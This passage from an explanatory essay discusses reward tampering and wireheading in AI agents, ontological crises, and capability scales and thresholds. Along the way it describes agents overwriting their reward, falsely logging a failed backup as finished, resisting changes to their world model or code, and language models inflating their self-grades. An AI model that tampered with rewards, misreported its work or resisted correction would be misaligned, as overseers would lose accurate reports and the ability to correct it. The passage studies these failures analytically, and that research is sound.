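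Cohen answers Turner's objection in a follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. The essay's example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, the agent has to work out where reward comes from in each game and then do whatever produces it. Cohen calls this deliberately optimising reward, and expects an agent that has learned the strategy to consider it in other settings and discover that it works there too.

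This shows that a broadly capable agent must be able to pursue reward, but not that it will do so in every situation. For example, a person can play a game for points one evening and not care about points the next morning. Cohen explains this by saying that people have innate drives as well as learned ones, and that a pure reinforcement learner would lack the innate ones. Modern language models aren't pure reinforcement learners either. They learn to predict text before they go through reinforcement learning, and their goals could come from both stages.

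Cohen concedes that some agents would never consider tampering. For an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, the simplest theory is that the world is a chessboard and that reward comes from winning. A theory that includes the computer running the game and the memory cell recording the result is much more complicated. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) also uses chess to contrast a "moderately intelligent" agent that tries to win with a "sufficiently intelligent" one that modifies its sensors. But programs have played chess far better than any human for many years without tampering. The capability that matters here is understanding one's own sensors and computer, which skill at chess does not provide.

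### A toy threshold

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from any experiment. An agent can earn 0.7 per step by honest work, or it can try to tamper with its reward. With probability $q$ the attempt succeeds and pays 1 per step from then on. If it fails, the agent gets 0 from then on, perhaps because its operators switch it off. Tampering is therefore worth $q$ per step on average, and the agent tampers once

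$$q > 0.7$$

If $q$ rises with capability, this is a real capability threshold. An agent with $q = 0.69$ works honestly and one with $q = 0.71$ tampers, although they want exactly the same thing. (Ring and Orseau's figure for the same honest reward was 0.77 because they credited the honest agent with a perfect reward whenever there is no box.)

The threshold depends heavily on what happens after a failure. Suppose the agent can return to honest work after a single step without pay, and that it has $T$ steps in all. It then tampers when

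$$qT + (1-q)\cdot 0.7\,(T-1) > 0.7\,T, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{0.7}{0.3\,T + 0.7}$$

With 100 steps to go, that is a success probability of just 2.3%.

Whether a more capable agent tampers also depends on how much reward it can get from honest work. Such an agent is probably better at the task as well as at tampering. If its honest reward rises to 0.99, it has little to gain from tampering, and in the version where failure is final, it needs to be 99% sure of success. So $q$ could rise with capability without ever exceeding the honest reward.

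Designers can also try to keep $q$ low by isolating or encrypting whatever computes the reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) don't expect such defences to scale indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find ways around most of them. In the toy calculation, a defence raises the level of capability at which $q$ passes 0.7, but such a level still exists.

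Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied the case in which tampering always succeeds, so that $q = 1$. They prove that if tampering is always available and gives a reward of 1, while the task never gives more than some $r_{\text{task}} < 1$, tampering earns at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ more reward than honest work. They then trained two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer questions and grade their own answers. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward depended on an external measure of quality.

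When Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence summaries of news stories and set its own reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With an external reward, accuracy was about 0.20. Self-grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the overconfidence existed without any incentive. On single-digit arithmetic, Mistral-7B learned both to solve the problems, getting 75% right, and to inflate its grades.

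The experiment confirms that training will reinforce tampering if tampering is easy. It can't reveal a capability threshold, because Africa and Ting gave the models control of the reward from the start, whereas in the argument an agent has to discover that control. A high grade also doesn't show that the model believes its summary is good, since training may just have taught it to write a high number.

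### Whether the agent would be deluded

The agent that looks after a company's servers might be rewarded based on a log that records whether the nightly backup finished. If the backup fails one night and the agent writes "finished" anyway, the log is false, but the agent may still know that the backup failed.

Ring and Orseau make a similar point about their reward-maximiser. Its observations contain a reward and other information, and it needs to overwrite only the reward. They compare it to a human drug user, but note that the agent keeps its ability to reason and to receive information from the world.

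The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents differ because they have to overwrite the observations themselves. Ring and Orseau describe them as blinding themselves. Nobody has fooled these agents, since they wrote the program, but they do lose grounding. If a bridge falls down while the box is on, the agent still believes the bridge is standing.

An agent that blinds itself to the world may not survive for long. Ring and Orseau examine this objection by letting the environment alter or delete the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the reward-maximiser's best strategy is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. It sets its reward to 1 and keeps watching for threats. The prediction-seeking agent has a harder choice, because looking for threats means seeing things it can't predict. The goal-seeking agent might hide, remove whatever threatens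 it, and only then turn on the box.

Everitt and colleagues add that an agent has less reason to corrupt an observation if it needs the same observation to plan. If the reward mechanism has a separate source of information, tampering becomes more attractive, but the agent can then feed the reward mechanism false information without distorting its own view of the world. Language models in training are often in this position, since a separate program or person scores their output.

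The argument therefore better supports a capability threshold for tampering than one for delusion. A highly capable reward-maximiser would probably understand very well anything that could switch it off, which is dangerous but close to the opposite of losing its grip on reality.

### Goals about the world

Designers might avoid the problem by giving the agent a goal about the world instead of a goal about its observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from everything it has done and seen, then calculate utility from the state of the world according to that model.

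One of Hibbard's examples has a switch that is either on or off, and the agent can see which. The switch can change only once every four steps, and when it does, its new position is random. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position. If it keeps watching, it can be right for certain on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, so its expected utility is

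$$\frac{3 \times 1 + 0.5}{4} = 0.875$$

The agent can also give itself false observations of the switch. But its utility depends on the switch in its model, and false observations would make the model less accurate. The agent would then have to guess, with an expected utility of 0.5, so it leaves its observations alone.

In this design, accurate observation is a means to the agent's goal. But Hibbard notes that if the environment is deterministic and the agent has learned it completely, further observation gains it nothing. The agent would then have no reason either to keep observing or to stop.

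Hibbard offers two examples rather than a general proof. The proposal also depends on a good model, because protecting the agent from deliberate self-deception does not prevent ordinary mistakes. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, acknowledges this dependence with the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

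Somebody also has to write the goal down, which may be very hard for a goal like "make humans happy" or for an agent whose internal states its designers can't interpret. Everitt and Hutter therefore keep the reward, but their agent treats it as evidence about an unknown "true" utility function, which it tries to learn and satisfy.

By itself this change achieves nothing, because the agent can tamper with the evidence. In one of their examples, a chess-playing agent is unsure whether its principal wants it to win or to lose:

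| What the principal wants | Probability | Value of a neutral position | Value of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent to win | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| The agent to lose | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to 1. It would treat a reward of 1 after a loss as proof that the principal wanted it to lose, and so become certain that it had done well. It expects a value of 1 from this plan and 0 from a neutral position, so it deceives itself about its purpose to make that purpose easier to fulfil.

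Everitt and Hutter block this with a constraint on the agent's actions. The agent may take an action only if, in every state the action could lead to, the rewards it predicts it will see have the same probabilities as the rewards its current beliefs about the goal imply. If it loses and tampers, it predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the goal give a reward of 1 only a one-in-three chance. The two don't match, so the plan is out. The agent has to judge losing by its current beliefs, at

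$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 1 = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

which is worse than the neutral position.

The constraint follows from an ordinary rule of good reasoning: before you look, you can't expect that looking will change your mind in a particular direction. In the paper's comparison, deciding to open the fridge shouldn't make you more confident that there is milk in it, but seeing the milk should. An agent that follows this rule can still learn from reward, but it can't plan to shift its own beliefs in a direction it chooses.

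Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states. The ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with a falsely high reward. In most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with accurate rewards. Their proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave open how to give a real system two sets of beliefs that match whenever its sensors are accurate. The constraint also removes only the incentive to tamper and doesn't rule out every sensor fault, since a sensor stuck at 0 would satisfy it whenever the agent expected 0 anyway.

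Everitt and colleagues later examined what happens to goals like Hibbard's when the agent's model changes. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2, and its model records this as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, a new model might record the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still interprets the numbers in the old way would then reward the opposite behaviour, although the world hasn't changed.

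An agent that foresees this may have a reason to keep its old model. This threatens its grip on reality more directly than the delusion box does, because an agent that won't revise its model can't correct its mistakes. Everitt and colleagues suggest either having the agent update the reward function together with the model, or designing it to plan as if it would always act on its current model, so that it has no reason to protect that model. Cohen argues that their solution to tampering with observations is unworkable in general because people would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand.

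### A change of concepts

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, starts from the problem that an agent's goal about the world has to be defined in terms of the agent's ontology, the set of things and states that its model contains. Designers state the goal in terms of an early ontology that they understand, but a more capable agent replaces that ontology with a better one. De Blanc argues that the new ontology may contain nothing that the old terms refer to, in which case the agent can't tell which outcomes its goal favours.

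De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. In its model, temperature depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms aren't fundamental or even clearly defined objects. If the new model doesn't include atoms, it isn't obvious how the agent should evaluate a state of the world. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

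A designer could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of observations, because the set of possible observations stays the same when the model changes. AIXI works this way. But de Blanc points out that a reward signal only stands in for the changes people want, and that the agent may try to manipulate it. The obvious way to prevent this manipulation is to state the goal in terms of the world, but such a goal can lose its meaning when the model improves.

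Designers could also prevent the agent's ontology from ever changing, but De Blanc says such an agent wouldn't be very powerful. This seems right for an agent that has to do science, and less so for one that sorts parcels.

The remaining claim is that the old goal has no meaning in the new model. De Blanc responds by looking for a way to translate the goal into that model, and he gives a procedure for simple cases.

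### Translating a goal in a corridor

An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so location 4 has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five locations. Where should it stand?

De Blanc's procedure looks for two translations, $\phi$ from the new model to the old and $\phi^{-1}$ from the old to the new. Each can spread a location over several others with different probabilities, and despite the notation they needn't be exact inverses. Let $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ describe what action $x$ does in the old and the new model, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ what the agent sees in each. The procedure tries to satisfy

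$$T_1^x \approx \phi^{-1}\, T_0^x\, \phi \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \approx A_0\,\phi$$

as well as the same conditions with the models swapped. In words, translating a location into the old model, acting there and translating the result back should give the same prediction as acting in the new model. And a location should look the same in both. A search program starts from random values and adjusts the translations to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

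The best of ten runs produced this translation:

| Location in the new model | Location in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The procedure matches the old ends to the new ends because they look different from everywhere else, and it stretches the middle to fill the gap. The utility of a new location is the average utility of its old counterparts, so only location 5 has any utility. The agent should therefore stand at the right end, which is the answer most people would have given.

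The translation isn't perfect. If the agent moves right from new location 4, both routes predict that it will arrive at 5. If it moves right from new location 3, the new model predicts that it will arrive at 4, but the route through the old model gives this only a 36% probability, and gives about 50% to the agent already being at the right end. Some mismatch is unavoidable because the old corridor is one step shorter.

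The mismatch is harmless for this goal, but a slightly different goal would expose it. Suppose the designers had wanted the agent to stay in the left half of the corridor, at old location 1 or 2. New locations 1 and 2 would then have a utility of 1, and new location 3 would have about one half. The procedure assigns a number to the middle of the new corridor even though the original goal doesn't settle whether the middle counts as the left half.

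De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models. The search also stopped at different translations depending on where it started, so an agent with a less lucky starting point might have settled on another one. And the two corridors are much more alike than classical and quantum physics are.

### Lost grounding or unsettled goals

The agent in the corridor knows more after its discovery than before. If someone lengthened or shortened the corridor, and the agent had a fair chance to find out, its beliefs would change accordingly. The discovery has improved its grounding and left only its goals in doubt. Similarly, if a monk learns that the saint's bones he has guarded all his life came from a goat, he loses his purpose but understands more about what he was guarding.

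An ontological crisis can occur whenever an agent changes its model, early or late, and it ends if the agent finds a good translation. So it isn't by itself a breakdown of epistemic stability, and it has no obvious connection with a single level $c^*$.

It could still lead to a breakdown if the agent protects its goal by refusing the better model. The monk could insist that the bones are human and that the anatomist is lying. An agent that did the same would keep its beliefs stable, but they would lose their grounding. The incentive that Everitt and colleagues identified favors this behavior. It requires an agent that plans around changes to its own model and can influence them, and how strongly it applies to any real system is unknown.

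A crisis could also look like a breakdown when it isn't one. Researchers who read a system's beliefs with a probe, as Dies and colleagues did, have to train the probe on human concepts. If the system replaced those concepts with better ones, the old probe might give scrambled or even reversed readings, just as the old reward function misread (0.1, 0.9). To distinguish this from a real loss of grounding, researchers would have to check whether the system still acts successfully on the subject in question.

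### Training on a model's own output

Model collapse also weakens a model's contact with reality, but it doesn't depend on high capability. It is the degradation that can occur when developers train each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Suppose the truth is a bell curve, and each model is a bell curve fitted to 100 samples from the model before it. If each fit uses the variance of its sample, it underestimates the variance by 1% on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, of the original, and after 500 it is below 1%. Rare events disappear first, because a sample of 100 often contains none of them. If each generation instead draws a tenth of its samples from the original curve, the expected variance never falls below 90% of its true value. Larger samples slow the narrowing, but stopping it requires fresh data from the original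 curve.

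## Capability scales and kinds of threshold

An AI system can be above or below $c^*$ only if there is a scale to place it on. The usual way to build one comes from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare students who took different exams.

### How a capability score works

Item response theory gives every exam question, or "item", a difficulty and every student an ability, and makes the chance of a right answer depend on the difference between the two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, do much the same for AI, with models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

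$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

If the slope is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. It scores 73% if its capability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a model whose capability is one unit above the difficulty scores 95%.

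The curve is S-shaped because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. As Ho and colleagues explain, a benchmark can't distinguish a bad model from a terrible one, since both get nothing right (or about a quarter right on four-option questions). It also can't distinguish a very good model from a superb one. Models now improve so quickly that their scores soon pass through the middle range of any one benchmark, where it best distinguishes between models, so long-run comparisons need to combine several benchmarks.

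A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the published scores, since none of these can be observed directly. Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark and model B only a hard one, both benchmarks have a slope of 1, and each model scored 50%. These scores alone don't show which model is better. But suppose a third model took both benchmarks and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. That places it two units above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the benchmarks are three units apart. A score of 50% means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so B is three units above A.

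Ho and colleagues joined around 40 benchmarks in this way and estimated the capabilities of around 200 models without running any new tests. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an ongoing version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho and colleagues, who had also used the models in practice, found the ranking plausible. They acknowledge that the index has the same faults as its benchmarks: developers can tune a model to particular tests, few tests resemble messy real work, and a model's score varies with how people run it.

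The method works worst for the strongest systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a private version of the index, which the company built from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for the new model, so its score had wide error bars. Because the S-curve flattens near 100%, a large difference in capability produces only a tiny difference in results on easy benchmarks. A model five units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 99.3%, and a model seven units above scores 99.9%. If $c^*$ exists, it may well lie where the scale is least precise.

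### Units and uneven abilities

Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. So does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope. The zero point and unit size are therefore conventions, as they are for degrees Celsius. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an early version of the index and 150 on a later one, only because Epoch had changed the scale.

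A more serious objection is that even the relative sizes of gaps are a matter of choice. Give each model a new score $C'=e^{C}$ and each benchmark a new difficulty $D'=e^{D}$. For a slope of 1, the formula becomes

$$\text{score}=\frac{C'}{C'+D'}$$

Replacing each score x with e^x leaves the predictions exactly the same, but models that scored 1, 2, 3 and 4 in successive years now score 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and 54.6. Steady progress on the original scale becomes exponential progress on the new one, and no benchmark result can show which scale is right.

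The original scale has some support if each unit multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, 2.72, on every benchmark with a slope of 1. A rise from 50% to 73% on these benchmarks then counts as the same size as a rise from 95.3% to 98.2%. But the factor is 7.4 on a benchmark with a slope of 2, and there is no reason why equal improvements in the odds of answering test questions should be equal amounts of ability.

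Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to any single scale. They take general intelligence to be the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that nobody can list and weight all those goals and environments without making arbitrary choices. One set of choices might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable set might give a very different score.

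Relabelling can't fix this, because different weights can change how the systems rank. Suppose model A scores 90 on coding and 40 on law, and model B scores 60 and 80. If both subjects count equally, B leads by 70 to 65. If coding counts for three quarters, A leads by 77.5 to 65. Anthropic found a milder form of this problem in its private index, where the choice of benchmarks was the greatest source of uncertainty. A different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview's strengths look larger or smaller.

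Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the intelligence of AI systems "strange" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes with brilliant insights and surprising mistakes in the same subject. They conclude that an obvious mistake doesn't by itself show that a system lacks great general ability. It wouldn't show that the system had lost its grip on reality either. Confidently misreading a clock might be a sign of illness in a person, but a language model might always have been bad at reading clocks.

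Capability scores are still useful for roughly ordering models built by similar methods, because such models tend to have similar profiles. The order is less trustworthy for a system with an unusual profile. Anyone claiming that a $c^*$ exists can also specify it by tasks instead of a single number, for example "systems that can run a company's servers for a month without help".

### Four kinds of threshold

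People use "threshold" for at least four different patterns:

| Kind | What happens to stability $S$ as capability rises | Everyday comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | It passes a level that somebody has judged unacceptable, with no sudden change there | The legal alcohol limit for drivers |
| Kink | It starts to fall faster, without a break in level | Tax due as income enters a higher band |
| Jump | It has one value just below $c^*$ and a clearly different one just above | The price of a letter at a weight limit |
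| Tipping point | It shifts to another state and doesn't return when capability falls by the same amount | A canoe that capsizes when someone leans too far |

A kink leaves developers time to notice that something is going wrong, but a jump may not. Developers can reverse a jump by returning to the previous level of capability, but that is not enough to reverse a tipping point.

The capability thresholds in companies' safety policies are the clearest examples of cut-offs. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company has met this threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It has also met the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the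 increase.

Anthropic explains in the system card that it wants the threshold, a doubling of the rate, to trigger early in a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development. A factor of 1.8 or 2.5 could have served the same purpose, since nothing in particular happens at exactly double. Anthropic also decides what it will do when a threshold is reached. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an earlier policy required the company to stop training at a threshold unless it was certain of safety, and Anthropic has since replaced this rule with more flexible responses.

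A clearly worded cut-off can still be hard to apply. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed. In August the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that July's models had already crossed the threshold, though Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. By early November, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the threshold looked "already crossed", according to a comment included in thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

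On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment, which it called uncertain, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be correct, because the assessment covers a single model and the filing covers where the company's research is heading.

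A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark trends show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had once recognised such an acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

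This kind of forecasting is possible because the quantity changes gradually. A company could similarly expect $S$ to fall below a chosen minimum within a year if earlier models had already shown a decline. Extending the trend would not predict a jump, meaning a break from that trend.

### What survives a change of scale

Since the units of capability are arbitrary, a claim about $c^*$ ought to remain true on any other scale that puts the systems in the same order. Let $g$ be a strictly increasing function, and give every system the new score $C'=g(C)$. Then

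$$C>c^* \iff C'>g(c^*)$$

The systems above $c^*$ on the old scale are exactly the systems above $g(c^*)$ on the new one. So if every system above $c^*$ on the old scale has a stability below $s_{\min}$, the basic claim also holds on the new scale, with $g(c^*)$ as the threshold.

Steepness does not survive. Suppose $S$ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 between scores of 150 and 151, and hardly changes anywhere else. On a graph this looks like a cliff. Now relabel the scores so that the interval between 150 and 151 takes up fifty units instead of one. The fall is then 0.008 per unit, a gentle slope, although no system has changed. In general,

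$$\frac{dS}{dC'}=\frac{dS/dC}{g'(C)}$$

and $g'$ can be as large or as small as one likes. So the statement that stability "falls steeply" past some score is partly a statement about how somebody chose to space the scores.

A true jump is different. If $S$ is 0.9 for every system up to $c^*$ and 0.5 for every system above it, however slightly, there is no interval between the two levels to stretch. Any continuous relabelling keeps the break. (A relabelling that is itself discontinuous could leave an empty gap in the scores at $c^*$, and someone could then imagine a smooth decline in the gap.)

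A jump is hard to tell from a slope in real data. With only ten models, a large drop between two neighbouring ones could be a jump or the two ends of a slope. Models with similar capability scores also guess at very different rates when they don't know an answer, so the results are scattered. Researchers need models of intermediate capability, and can produce some by training several sizes of the same model or by saving copies during training.

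Kinks are less robust than jumps, because changing the capability scale can remove them. Suppose $S$ falls by 0.01 per unit below a score of 150 and by 0.02 per unit above it. If we stretch every unit above 150 into two, the graph becomes a single straight line. A smooth relabelling can't remove a kink, but we have no independent reason to require the relabelling to be smooth. The same applies to a kink in the index over time.

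Anthropic's definition of doubled progress avoids the problem in principle. It requires as much progress in one year as two years would have brought at the normal rate. This compares the times taken to reach a given level, which don't depend on how the level is labeled. But someone has to estimate what the normal rate would have brought, usually by extending a straight line. That estimate depends on the scale, because a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another.

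A tipping point depends only on the order of capability levels. Suppose stability collapses when capability rises past 160 and recovers only when capability falls below 140. Between those levels, the same system can be stable or unstable at the same capability, depending on whether its capability was last below 140 or above 160. The same is true for any other two numbers in the same order.

### Turning capability down

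Testing for a tipping point requires lowering capability as well as raising it. Successive generations of models don't allow this because they mostly get better. The most convenient way to vary a single model's capability is to change how much thinking it may do per task. Anthropic's private index scores the same model separately at different thinking and effort settings, so these settings do change measured capability.

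An experimenter could raise the setting in steps from 1 to 10 and then lower it again, measuring $S$ at each step. If $S$ collapses at step 7 on the way up, there is a tipping point if it recovers only at step 3 on the way down, but not if it recovers at step 7.

A model usually starts each task with no memory of the last one, so whatever went wrong at step 7 would be gone at the next measurement, and the experiment could never find a tipping point. The test needs something that persists, such as a single long run or a set of notes. For example, the agent described earlier that runs a power grid and wrongly suspects attackers might, with plenty of thinking time, construct an elaborate theory of the attack and write it in its log. If the experimenter then cuts the thinking time, the agent may read the log and go on believing the theory. That would be a tipping point for the agent together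 with its log, but if deleting the log restores normal behaviour, the model itself has not changed.

Further training changes the model itself. To test whether a collapsed model can recover, researchers would have to continue from the damaged model and reverse whatever caused the damage. Restoring a copy saved before the collapse would undo the damage, but it would not test recovery, because that copy never collapsed.

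The nearest evidence comes from grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, then suddenly learns the general rule much later in training. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a theoretical model of grokking by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, in which a two-layer network learns modular addition, like adding hours on a clock. Memorising and generalising are competing stable states, and Rubin and colleagues found hysteresis between them, meaning that the network's state depends on its history as well as its current settings. So training can produce tipping points. But this is a toy network, and the shift improves its understanding of the rule, so the result doesn't directly support the claim that a large model's beliefs would collapse.

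### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Researchers have already argued at length about sudden changes in language models, but those changes were gains in ability. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", which large models had but small models lacked, and which nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

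In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these leaps came from how the models were scored. As Hong and Hong summarise the argument, a model's skill can improve smoothly while an all-or-nothing score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced such scores with continuous ones, most of the curves became smooth.

A task with many steps shows how this works. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, a single error ruins the result, and errors are independent, then a task of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. For 100 steps:

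| Reliability per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

A model whose per-step accuracy rises from 90% to 95% makes half as many errors but still fails almost every long task. A rise from 99% to 99.9% takes it from failing most of those tasks to completing nine in ten.

The same calculation gives a rough idea of what may have happened with addition. Suppose that a sum is right when three digits are right, and that the digits are independent. Accuracy per digit is then the cube root of the score, or 22%, 43% and 93% for the three models. Progress seems to have sped up if we look at whole-sum accuracy, which rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size between the first two models and by about 19 between the last two. But accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling and then by about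 13, which looks like a slowdown. Digits in a sum aren't really independent, because of carrying, and there was no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters to show the shape of the curve in that range.

Relabelling a scale with a continuous, increasing function such as $p^{100}$ can make a gentle slope very steep, but it can't create a true jump. A pass mark can create one. If a model counts as competent at 50% and incompetent at 49.9%, the result jumps even when the underlying score doesn't.

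The steep curve is still accurate. A customer who needs all 100 steps done cares about the rise from 37% to 90%, and gains nothing from earlier improvements that still left the model unable to finish. The choice of metric matters when people infer from a steep curve that something inside the model must have changed abruptly.

Krakauer and colleagues mention researchers who doubt that the smooth curves are as general as Schaeffer and colleagues suggested, and others who attribute emergent abilities to larger models making better use of instructions and of examples in the prompt. They also argue that suddenness is the wrong test for emergence. In physics, a liquid's flow is an emergent property of its molecules because a few large-scale quantities describe it well, and it doesn't have to appear abruptly. Similarly, evidence of emergence in a language model would be a new, simpler internal representation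 that the model uses to solve problems. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, also thinks that the debate about metrics focuses on the wrong question, but concludes that the abilities really are emergent, because they come from the joint behaviour of many simple parts and nobody can derive them from the parts one by one.

Hong and Hong looked for an abrupt change that doesn't depend on how a test is scored. They trained a very small language model, with 3.6 million parameters, to produce Shakespeare one character at a time, and tracked statistics such as average word length and the number of correct and incorrect words. Several of these changed together early in training, when random fragments gave way to coherent words. This change was not visible in the model's prediction error, the standard measure of training progress.

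The result suggests that a model's behaviour can reorganise quickly while its average error declines smoothly. It doesn't fully answer Schaeffer and colleagues, because the scoring is still all-or-nothing on a small scale, with a word counted as correct only if all of its letters are right. It also comes from one tiny model. Work on grokking that Hong and Hong describe suggests that the internal structures that solve the problem form gradually while accuracy on new examples stays flat, and then accuracy jumps.

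### When a collapse comes from the metric

A gradual decline can likewise look like a sudden breakdown. Suppose an agent has to keep track of its situation through 100 steps, and a single false belief about what it has already done spoils the run. If its reliability slips from 99.9% per step to 99%, the share of runs without an error drops from 90% to 37%. An observer who sees only that share might conclude that the agent has lost its grip on reality. The agent's error rate has risen from one in a thousand steps to one in a hundred, which is a real and serious decline but isn't evidence of a jump.

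The share of clean runs can fall even as agents improve, because developers give more capable systems longer tasks. An agent that is 99.9% reliable per step completes 90% of 100-step runs cleanly, but only 37% of 1,000-step runs. A newer agent that makes half as many errors per step completes 61% of 1,000-step runs cleanly. If the older agent is tested on 100 steps and the newer one on 1,000, stability would seem to fall by almost a third as capability rises. Researchers should compare systems on runs of the same length and also report the error rate per step.

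Measures of belief can produce the same illusion if they use a cut-off. A probe might count a statement as one of the model's beliefs when it assigns the statement a probability above 50%. If a hundred statements are at 52%, a drop of three percentage points in each removes all hundred from the count at once, even though the probabilities have changed only slightly.

The choice of metric can also hide a real collapse. If an agent suddenly became certain, past some level of capability, that all its instructions came from an impostor, its average accuracy over thousands of beliefs would hardly change. So replacing an all-or-nothing score with a smooth average, which was the right correction for addition, could hide the breakdown that people worry about. Researchers would have to score beliefs about the agent's own situation separately, then check whether any sudden drop remains when they use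 the underlying probabilities and test more systems of intermediate capability.

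## Whether more capable models know what they do not know

Testers have compared many recent models on one part of epistemic stability, a model's ability to tell which questions it can't answer. If this ability broke down past some capability level $c^*$, the most capable models should be worse at it than somewhat less capable ones.

### A test that penalises wrong answers

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, built AA-Omniscience to test whether models know what they do not know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including tax, law, medicine and Python libraries. A program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25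 is partially correct, and 28.0 is wrong.

The models have no search engine or other tools. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. If a model gives $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and declines $a$ times, then

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{guessing rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

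A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right answer raises it, and declining to answer leaves it unchanged. A model that declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models tested in November 2025.

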